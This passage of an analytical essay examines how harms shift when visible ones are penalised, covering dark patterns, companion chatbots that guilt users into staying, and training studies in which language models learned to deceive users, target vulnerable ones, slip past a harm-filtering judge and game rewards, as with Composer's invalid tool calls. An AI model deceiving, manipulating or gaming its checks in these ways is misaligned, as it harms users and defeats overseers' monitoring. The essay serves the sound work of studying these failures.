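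"Newly evolved" seems to mean partly that earlier tools didn't look for these patterns, so the finding may not show displacement. One of the nine patterns is a first page that doesn't explain in plain language what a cookie is, and many banners from 2018 presumably didn't explain it either. Someone would need to measure the same sites before and after enforcement to show that they switched.

Some of the nine are also easy to see. One German site charged visitors €4 to refuse tracking, and a Spanish newspaper charged €36. Publishers defend this as a fair choice between paying and seeing personalised ads, while most regulators and scholars think it conflicts with the GDPR. Regulators put pressure on designs they can show to be illegal, so a company may choose one that is hard to prosecute, even if it irritates people. Pressure from complaints would favour designs that people don't notice, and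 those may be quite different.

### California's ban

California was the first US state to ban various dark patterns in the process people use to tell companies not to sell or share their data. In March 2024, after the ban took effect, Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process*, tried to opt out at 330 websites of large companies. The companies fully resolved 74% of the requests, compared with 40% in an earlier study by Consumer Reports. Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that the law has helped. It may well have, but the earlier study covered data brokers, which probably cooperate less than other companies because their business is trading personal information.

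Only 31.5% of the sites in the main analysis were free of dark patterns. Some patterns were legal because of gaps in the law, such as giving people no clear confirmation that their request had gone through (21.2% of sites). But banned patterns were also common, and the most frequent of them, making people confirm their identity, appeared at 24.3% of sites. If companies had been replacing banned designs with permitted ones, the banned ones should have become rare.

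The two most common banned patterns also both appear only after someone has submitted a request, so an inspector who looked only at the opt-out page would miss them. This is consistent with companies keeping the violations that are hardest to spot, but Tran and colleagues looked at each site only once, so the patterns may have been there all along.

The closest thing to evidence of switching is a finding that Strahilevitz's team has not yet published. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that, according to the team, California's rules are working, but companies are exploiting gaps in them and developing new kinds of dark pattern that regulators didn't anticipate. Strahilevitz helped write those rules, so he has a reason to think well of them, but this also makes the admission about new patterns more credible. The law school gives no figures to show how much the new patterns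 offset the gains.

### People who know what they want to protect

Sceptics of regulation argue that people can learn to recognise and avoid dark patterns. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* with a fake video-streaming service called Air Studios, which used real film titles and artwork. More than 1,500 people signed up, thinking they were testing the site, and made six choices about their data as they did so. The researchers told half of them to choose whatever protected their privacy most and the rest to choose as they normally would.

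Some people then met dark patterns, such as extra clicks to refuse, a less private option selected in advance, or nagging prompts to reconsider choices they had already made. The instruction to protect privacy helped somewhat, but the designs still got many of these people to give up data. The designs worked on rich and poor, young and old, and people at every level of education. Luguri and Strahilevitz had found that less educated people were more susceptible, especially to the mild design, so it is unclear how much education protects people.

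This experiment also helps with the question of who decides what counts as a harm when the person affected doesn't object. Kugler and colleagues found that a large majority of people opted out of having their data sold when they could see the option. So if a design hides that option and fewer people take it, we can say the design works against most people's wishes without waiting for them to complain.

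It also suggests that naming a harm is not always enough to protect users from it. The people who had been told to guard their privacy knew it was at risk, and many still lost some of it. If users can't protect themselves from a known risk even when they try, their vigilance is unlikely to help much against one they don't know about.

### Chatbots that don't want users to leave

A chatbot can do in conversation what these websites do with buttons. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion chatbots do when a user says goodbye. In chat records from three sources, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in long ones. The company can tell from a goodbye that it is about to lose the user's attention.

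The team audited six popular companion apps by having a language model play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, the model exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellbeing app run as a public benefit corporation, produced none.

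De Freitas and colleagues then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and got one of six replies, then could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of the replies and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app or to speak badly of it.

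| Tactic | Example of a reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to quit (0–100) | Intention to speak badly of the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | A neutral goodbye | – | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Curiosity | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 | 48 | 39 |
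| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 | 70 | 62 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% | 63 | 74 | 67 |

The tactic that kept people talking longest caused no detectable backlash. People who got the curiosity reply stayed six times as long as the control group and sent an average of 3.6 messages, compared with 0.23, but they didn't enjoy the conversation any more. In the later experiment, this reply scored no worse than the control on any measure of backlash, including whether people thought the company was liable and deserved to be sued. The "leaving already" reply scored worse only on liability. The replies that used neediness or restraint scored worse than the control on every measure. After the first experiment, some participants complained on Reddit, using the words "clingy",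 "whiny" and "possessive".

With the identity-theft plan, the design that annoyed people also sold the most, so a firm had to give up sales to avoid a backlash. A chatbot company, however, could switch from restraint to curiosity, and users would stay 50% longer and stop complaining. If the harm is the extra time people spend against their intentions, this would be displacement in the full sense.

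These results call for some caution. The control reply in the later experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", and the curiosity reply might have looked worse next to a warmer goodbye. People also rated the curiosity reply as more manipulative than the control, so they could recognise the trick when asked, but they didn't mind it enough to quit or complain. It took less than two minutes of their time on average. That would matter if it happened every evening for years, but the experiments involved a single conversation.

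The audit also gives some evidence that companies had not settled on the tactic that provokes the least backlash. Appeals to curiosity made up only 15.5% of the manipulative replies, while the three tactics that made people want to quit made up roughly half. Perhaps the companies had not optimised these replies, or had not faced enough pressure to. On several of the apps the chatbots play characters, and a possessive character may refuse to let someone go because that suits the part. Companion apps have since attracted lawsuits and legislation, so repeating the audit now would be a good test. If pressure is displacing harm, needy and coercive replies should have become rarer and appeals to curiosity more common.

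*DarkBench* (2025) could make such checks easier. It describes six kinds of dark pattern in language models and tests for them with 660 prompts, which language models helped write from handwritten examples. It put the prompts to 14 models and used other models to judge the answers. A company could run a test like this on every candidate version before release. But the judges work from written descriptions, so they will find only the patterns somebody has described. De Freitas and colleagues read the apps' replies before deciding on their categories, which is slower but gave them a chance to find tactics that weren't on anyone's list.

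## Training experiments: what language models learn when obvious misconduct is filtered out

Outside auditors can't tell how companion apps' chatbots came to use one tactic and not another, but researchers in a laboratory can train a model on users' approval, block one kind of misconduct and see what replaces it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) reports the most direct test of this kind, an early one that used small models.

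### How the training worked

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, then retrained the model to make replies like those in the top group more likely and those in the bottom group less likely. They repeated the process with each new version and more users until the ratings levelled off, then kept the version with the highest ratings, as a company presumably would.

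They built four settings in which they expected bad behaviour to pay.

| Setting | The user | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes an urge to drink, gamble, steal and so on | Encouragement | Encourage the urge and leave out the consequences |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
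| Politics | Asks a loaded political question | Agreement | Agree, however extreme the view |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, table or ticket | Not mentioning that the booking failed | Claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

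### The booking assistant

One simulated user wants three tickets to *Hamilton* for his parents' anniversary. The assistant calls the booking tool, which returns a database error that the user can't see. If the assistant mentions the error, he tends to give a low rating, so after training on ratings alone, the assistant often says the booking succeeded.

Williams and colleagues then had a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before each round of retraining and remove the ones it considered harmful. They told the judge that users couldn't see the tool's responses and that hiding an error from users counted as deception. With this filter, the assistant stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and instead talked users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

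To see why, suppose users rate a false confirmation 8 out of 10, a gentle discouragement 6 and an honest report of the error 3. Ratings alone favour the false confirmation. If the judge removes false confirmations but misses discouragement, the best-rated conversations left are the ones where the assistant talked the user out of the trip. This is the move from version A to version B in the earlier model with one visible and one unnamed harm. The honest report, like version C, is still rated below the alternative.

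This is displacement, since discouragement became the main tactic only once the filter was in place. The change may still have left users better off. Turning up at the theatre without tickets ruins a family's evening, which may be worse than staying at home and missing an outing they might have arranged some other way. But the family will complain about the ruined evening and probably not about the missed outing.

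The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to measure how often the assistant used each tactic. So the same model let discouragement through when asked whether a conversation was harmful, but could detect it when asked about that behaviour specifically. A stronger judge might have detected it with either question. Still, the result suggests that a filter's success depends on whether someone has already described what it should look for.

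The error message in the *Hamilton* example also included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. This may help explain why the assistant switched to discouraging the purchase rather than to some other tactic, since discouraging it is, in a way, following that instruction. The message doesn't explain the switch itself, because it was there with and without the filter.

### Where filtering helped

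Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour. The researchers tried four versions, and none was clearly the best. One asked the judge a general question about harm, another gave it a written list of principles, a third had it score harm from 1 to 5, and the fourth used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do.

The researchers measured harm in everything the trained model wrote, including the kinds of replies the judge tended to miss. Where overall harm fell, the filter had therefore done more than swap one harm for another, and both the harms the judge caught and those it tended to miss seem to have declined. The researchers report a switch to a subtler tactic mainly in the booking setting.

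The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed subtle steering, so a lot of it stayed in the training data. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The second failure is harder to fix with a better judge, because each borderline conversation may be acceptable on its own.

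### Harm to a few users, and tests that miss it

Most people would not rate a chatbot highly for encouraging them to drink, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which only some users rated harmful encouragement highly. Even when these users made up 2% of the population, the model learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

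At first, the users' profiles contained strong hints, describing susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. A follow-up used equal numbers of susceptible and other users, whose profiles differed only in whether they liked red or blue, and the model learned to target the users who liked red. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the rest.

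Such harm is hard to find by sampling. If a company reads 100 conversations chosen at random, it should expect two with susceptible users, and it has about a 13% chance of finding none. User ratings don't reveal the harm either, because the users who are harmed have just given the chatbot a thumbs up.

Standard tests did no better. The team tested its models twice for sycophancy and once for toxic language, and training on user ratings often did not change their scores. With 2% of users susceptible, the model scored the same as before training. This is unsurprising, because one of the sycophancy tests consists of quiz questions with added remarks such as "I think the answer is...", which has little to do with encouraging a particular man to keep smoking.

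The researchers also mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the test scores, so anyone comparing them would conclude that the model had become safer.

### How far the result carries

The users were simulated, and the settings were partly rigged. The booking tool kept failing, and in the advice setting, users who tried something harmful had a good time. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it is. They argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, since a few real users who reward bad advice would be enough to produce the behaviour. That is reasonable for the therapy setting, but the filtered booking experiment, which shows displacement most clearly, has no similar result to support it.

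Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These are small by commercial standards. The conversations were short too, with one or two replies each. Training on conversations with up to ten replies was unstable and produced no more harm than before.

### An earlier experiment with human judges

Two months earlier, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, seemed to find a similar effect with real people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using a score that imitates human judgements. The team hired 35 people, who had three minutes to check each answer about a long text, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to check each computer program.

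A program's score depended only on whether it passed the two easiest tests. After the model was trained, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, though the programs were hardly more often correct. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, and on one version of the reading task the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. As at the software firm whose developers delete error messages, wrong answers were about as common as before but harder to spot.

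However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in Wen and colleagues' code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They are unlikely to be motivated by hostility to the idea, since they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll co-led the booking experiments. Wen and colleagues' figures are weak evidence until someone repeats the other experiments with corrected code.

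### Training on sales, votes and engagement

Training on approval has much the same effect on newer models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) told Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to stay truthful while writing sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people with different personalities each chose between two messages. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages and, in a second method, on the audience's comments as well. GPT-4o then checked the messages for harmful content. The results for the second method follow.

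| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

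Nine of the ten rates rose. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation fell by more than a quarter. So audiences don't always reward falsehood, even within the same task.

The gains in popularity were modest. Qwen's trained posts beat the untrained ones 57.5% of the time, while its trained sales pitches won only 50.5% of the time and still became less honest. When El and Zou showed people pairs of pitches that Llama had written before and after training, people preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This suggests that the simulated shoppers' preferences were fairly close to those of real shoppers.

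One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another put a bombing's death toll at 80, when the news story said at least 78. The audience couldn't penalise either mistake because it saw the messages but not the facts behind them. But El and Zou didn't filter out the obvious falsehoods, so their experiment can't show whether a filter would have produced subtler ones.

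*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes a little closer to that question because it separates kinds of misleading language. Training on feedback raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering. Paltering means misleading someone with true statements, so a filter that removed only false statements would miss it.

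One proposed remedy is to ask for ratings later. *RLHS* (2025) shows human or AI raters a simulated outcome of the chatbot's advice before they rate it. In the booking setting, this should end false confirmations, because the user would give his rating after being turned away at the theatre. It might do much less about discouragement, because a user who decided not to go never finds out that the tool failed and may remember the advice as sensible.

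### Models trained on real users

Companies that train on real users' reactions have run into some of the same problems. When Han and colleagues trained Meta's preference model on heart reactions, it sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data with a simple classifier helped only marginally, so the team relied on a separate safety score. Even so, the versions trained to earn hearts did somewhat worse on safety than the baseline.

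*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, describes fifteen versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions released after the launch did so. The most effective raised use per active user by 19.4%. The team considered users' reactions too noisy to be the main training reward, so they relied mostly on the preferences of trained annotators. A model predicting thumbs up served only to help select training examples, alongside a model predicting whether the user would send another message within ten minutes.

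They also tracked faults such as needless refusals, preachy replies, repeated phrases and walls of text, most of which became rarer. The twelfth version overused emojis and lowered engagement among active users, so they corrected this in the next version. Users notice and dislike these faults. The measures don't include whether people talk for longer than they meant to, and a reply such as "You're leaving already?" could score well on the measure of whether the user sends another message within ten minutes. Engagement and visible quality rose together, but these results don't show whether less visible harms became more or less common.

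The closest parallel to the booking assistant comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI model called Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe retraining Composer on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Composer has to call tools to edit code, and the team at first discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never count against it. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

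Composer then learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Like the discouraging remarks about the weather, the questions looked considerate and let Composer avoid a task that might have earned a bad rating.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulation, and that each attempt to cheat them effectively becomes a bug report. This is plausible for programmers, who soon find out whether their code works, but less so for someone asking a chatbot whether to have another drink. The team noticed the problem with clarifying questions when its own monitoring showed a sharp fall in the share of replies containing edits, and it changed the reward to fix this. It didn't credit user complaints with the discovery.

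## Social media: what happened when companies changed their attention metrics

Cursor's team stopped Composer from asking needless questions by changing what they rewarded. Social media companies have made similar changes for much longer, on products with far more users. YouTube and Facebook mostly replaced one engagement metric with another. Each new metric was a new goal, so Christiano's distinction between what a feed optimises for and how it does so suggests that the changes should have gone well, but the new goals were mostly close to the old ones.

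### YouTube: clicks, watch time and surveys

In early 2011, YouTube's engineers were optimising its recommendation system for clicks, and views rose sharply. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, the team realised that users were often hopping between videos instead of finishing long ones. The metric rewarded any video that attracted a click, even if the viewer left at once. When YouTube explained why it was changing the metric, it cited "cleavage thumbnails" as an example of the problem.

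In 2012 YouTube switched its metric to watch time, first for suggested videos and then for search. It summed up the search experiment as "less clicking, more watching". A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the aim had been to reduce deceptive clickbait.

To see what each metric favours, suppose YouTube shows four videos to 1,000 people each, with these made-up results:

| Video | Clicks | Average viewing time | Total watch time | Viewers who were glad they watched |
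|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 200 | 15 seconds | 50 minutes | 5% |
| Repair tutorial | 60 | 4 minutes | 240 minutes | 90% |
| Stunt that never happens | 50 | 10 minutes | 500 minutes | 20% |
| Conspiracy film | 30 | 20 minutes | 600 minutes | 90% |

A system that maximises clicks promotes videos with misleading thumbnails. Maximising watch time ranks those videos last, but it favours conspiracy films and stunts over tutorials. Critics inside and outside YouTube made a similar complaint to Fortune, saying that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By 2019 YouTube was working on a new metric, "quality watch time".

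YouTube also began to survey viewers. OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?* quotes YouTube's explanation that someone may have "hung on for a long time hoping for a payoff" that never came. Tubular Labs' *What Is YouTube Watch Time?* says the company now uses surveys, likes and shares alongside watch time. In the example, counting only the minutes of viewers who were glad they watched cuts the stunt's total from 500 minutes to 100 and puts the tutorial ahead of it. The conspiracy film still comes first, with 540 minutes, because its viewers believed and enjoyed it.

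The switch to watch time probably did reduce clickbait, since a video that people abandon after 15 seconds now earns very little. The case that it shifted the harm to offensive or extreme videos is weaker. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites later studies which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step. Offensive videos were also a visible harm, since people complained loudly about them.

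The extra watching is a better candidate for displacement. Viewers who fall for a misleading thumbnail realize it within seconds and are annoyed, but someone who meant to watch for ten minutes and stayed for an hour may have enjoyed most of it, and the metric counts the extra fifty minutes as a success. YouTube openly expected viewing time to rise. Whether the extra time harmed people is still disputed, and the first jury to consider the question reached its verdict in 2026.

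The surveys should help with videos that people regret. That would be a joint improvement if viewers' regrets are a good guide to what harms them, but the conspiracy film shows how they might not be.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's best-known change began with a commercial problem in late 2017, when users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. According to CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the company decided that December to rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions". The metric was meant to encourage exchanges between friends and family. KEYT reports that Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

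*What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes the points that the Wall Street Journal found in internal documents:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the score for how closely the people knew each other. The points in the table did not depend on whether an exchange was friendly. A photo of a neighbour's baby would get 100 points if a hundred people liked it, while a post about guns would get 300 if ten people argued at length under it.

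In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to say that publishers' most divisive work was going viral, which gave them a reason to make more of it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report his example, a BuzzFeed list of remarks that white people supposedly make. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, and many of the comments came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did poorly. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives the value of a text comment as 15 to 30 points, depending on its length. Before any multipliers, the list's comments alone were therefore worth the same as 240,000 to 480,000 likes.

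Facebook's own researchers similarly found, in a 2019 internal report, that the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion, religion and guns, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages (summarised in Nieman Lab, 2021).

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) describes how Facebook used the emoji reactions "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to decide what to show people. From 2017, each counted for five likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the article's headline, with some reason, because Facebook was rewarding strong reactions in general, including "love".

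One employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." Both remarks appear in Machine Learning Times' *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, an extract from the same article. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. By September 2020 the company had cut emoji reactions to between zero and two points. It eventually set "angry" to zero, and *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds* notes that this had no effect on engagement.

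It's unclear whether this was displacement. Divisive posts seem to have become more prominent after the change, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on users' complaints. But the internal reports didn't compare Facebook with a similar platform that had kept its old metric, so angrier politics may explain some of the rise. Facebook was also mainly trying to reverse a fall in its own numbers rather than remove a harm people had complained about. The episode is therefore better evidence that an engagement metric can produce a harm its designers didn't intend than that public pressure can.

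The later correction may be more informative. If points for anger added nothing to engagement, Facebook could have dropped them without losing anything, yet it took about three years to do so. In the earlier model, a company keeps a harmful version because it earns more, but Facebook seems to have kept one partly because it hadn't checked whether it did. Removing the points probably reduced misinformation and toxicity along with anger, since the same posts tended to contain all three, which would make the change a joint improvement.

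### What Twitter users wanted to see

People may argue under a post because they enjoy arguing, so researchers have to ask people whether a feed gives them what they want. Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting what a user would do with each one, such as reply to it, retweet it or linger on it for two minutes.

The team recruited 806 American users and had them install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person and hid them from view. The team also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, then mixed the two sets and asked the person about every tweet. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied among the latest tweets.

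| What the researchers asked about | Algorithm's choices compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

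Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm picked, which made them a little happier as well as angrier. But they liked its political picks less than the political tweets they would have seen without it. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so the company's main measure did not show that people liked these political picks less.

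One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common, and the new selection did not significantly improve readers' opinion of those opponents.

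People had filtered out only the hostility they disliked. The hostility they didn't mind stayed in their feeds, and this is the leftover harm that the earlier newsfeed argument predicts, since each user is content with her own feed. YouTube's satisfaction surveys could have the same weakness. The team partly solved the problem by breaking ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile one. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side, but the method works only for a harm that someone has already thought to measure.

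The study looked at only one moment, its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the algorithm had picked about half the tweets available for the new ranking. It also isn't clear that the effects last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Guess and colleagues changed people's Facebook and Instagram feeds and found no significant effect on hostility towards political opponents up to three months later. But changing some people's feeds doesn't change what publishers write, so that experiment didn't test Peretti's complaint that Facebook's metric had given publishers a reason to write differently.

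### Paying people to leave

Usage data can't show how people would feel without the product. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want to give it up for four weeks, then paid a random group $102 each to do it. *Effects of social media on well-being* (Bownds, 2020) reports that the people who gave it up spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised. They also reported higher wellbeing and used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

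That last result counts against treating time on Facebook as proof of its value. If people had been using it as much as they wanted to, most should have gone back to their old habits. After a month away, some of them seem to have learned that they wanted it less than they had thought.

However, the gain in wellbeing was small, at about 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The same average could come from a slight gain for everybody or from a gain of one standard deviation for 9% of people and nothing for the rest, and these would call for quite different responses.

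Scientific American cites research suggesting that social media can be addictive in roughly the way gambling is, but also evidence that young people who use it in moderation have higher wellbeing than those who don't use it. The second finding compares different people, so it may only mean that teenagers with more friends have more reason to be on social media.

Meta, which owns Facebook, also ran a deactivation study. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the study using filings made public in November 2025 in a lawsuit by US school districts. In 2020, in a project code-named Mercury, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week without it, people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filings,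 Meta then stopped the research, did not publish the findings, and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone says the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, as Firstpost reports. Fast Company reports that he objected specifically to the study's failure to overcome "expectation effects". People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting just because they expect to. But according to the filing, some Meta staff thought the findings were valid.

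Stone's objection is serious, and it also applies to Allcott and colleagues, since nobody can give up Facebook without knowing it. But it seems a better reason to design another study than to end the project. Researchers could record what participants expect beforehand and check whether only those who expected to feel better did. The account also comes from the plaintiffs, who chose which documents to quote.

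If the filing is right, bad press led Meta to discount the result of Mercury, a study that measured harm without relying on complaints. Lawsuits could discourage companies from running such studies at all, because plaintiffs' lawyers now show juries what companies' own researchers found. Mercury ended before most of these lawsuits, so it isn't evidence that they have had this effect.

### A product that its own users would pay to remove

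In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues used experiments with real incentives to measure how much college students valued TikTok and Instagram. Brookings (2026) reports that TikTok users would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access, given how many others were using it. When fewer students on campus had it, the figure dropped to $39. The researchers then asked the same users how much money they would want in exchange for switching TikTok off for the whole campus, themselves included. On average, they were instead willing to pay $24 to make it happen.

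The two answers are consistent. Suppose the average user values a campus without TikTok at $0. She would pay $24 to get there, so she values her present situation at −$24. Losing TikTok while everyone else kept it would leave her another $55 worse off.

| Situation | Value to the average user over four weeks |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus has TikTok | $0 |
| Everybody has it, including her | −$24 |
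| Everybody has it except her | −$79 |

She can choose only between the last two rows, so she sensibly keeps the app and behaves just like someone who loves it. An A/B test also compares only these two rows, because it changes the app for randomly chosen individuals while everyone around them carries on as before. She has no reason to complain about the app's design either, since a better design would only make it worse to be the one person without it. The harm comes from the difference between the first row and the second, and no individual can move between them. Even if TikTok shut down across a whole campus, the usage data would show only that usage had stopped, and somebody would still have to ask the students whether they were glad.

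This also means that comparing users with non-users can be misleading. In the table, the student with TikTok is $55 better off than the student without it, although both would prefer that it didn't exist. So a survey that finds moderate users happier than non-users doesn't show that the product is good for either group. When Bursztyn and colleagues included students who didn't use TikTok, the average amount students would pay to switch it off rose from $24 to $43.

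These are averages, and many students were better off with the apps. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a 2024 version of the study found that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because of the platforms. College students may also feel left out more keenly than other people. The result also seems to conflict with that of Allcott and colleagues, whose participants left Facebook on their own and felt slightly better. Perhaps people overestimate how much they will miss an app, in which case −$79 is too low.

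The students recognised the harm as soon as a researcher asked the right question, so it isn't strictly an unnamed harm. But none of the metrics in the product feedback loop would have detected it. Switching from clicks to watch time, or from likes to comments, would leave it unchanged or make it worse.

### The trials over addictive design

Early in 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a Los Angeles jury the usual argument for trusting engagement. If people weren't having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" The students Bursztyn and colleagues studied provide one answer. The plaintiff's lawyers gave another when they argued that Meta had built a product that was hard to put down.

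The plaintiff, known as Kaley or KGM, was 20. She had started on YouTube at six, which must have been around the time it switched its metric to watch time, and joined Instagram at 11. US law largely protects platforms from liability for what users post, so her lawyers argued that the design itself was defective. They pointed to infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, replied that she had suffered abuse at home and that her own therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The lack of such a record is some evidence for the companies, but one would also expect it if the harm was real and nobody had thought to blame an app.

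The jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a substantial factor in her difficulties, not whether it was the only cause. On 25 March it found against both companies and awarded her $6 million, with Meta to pay 70%. A judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

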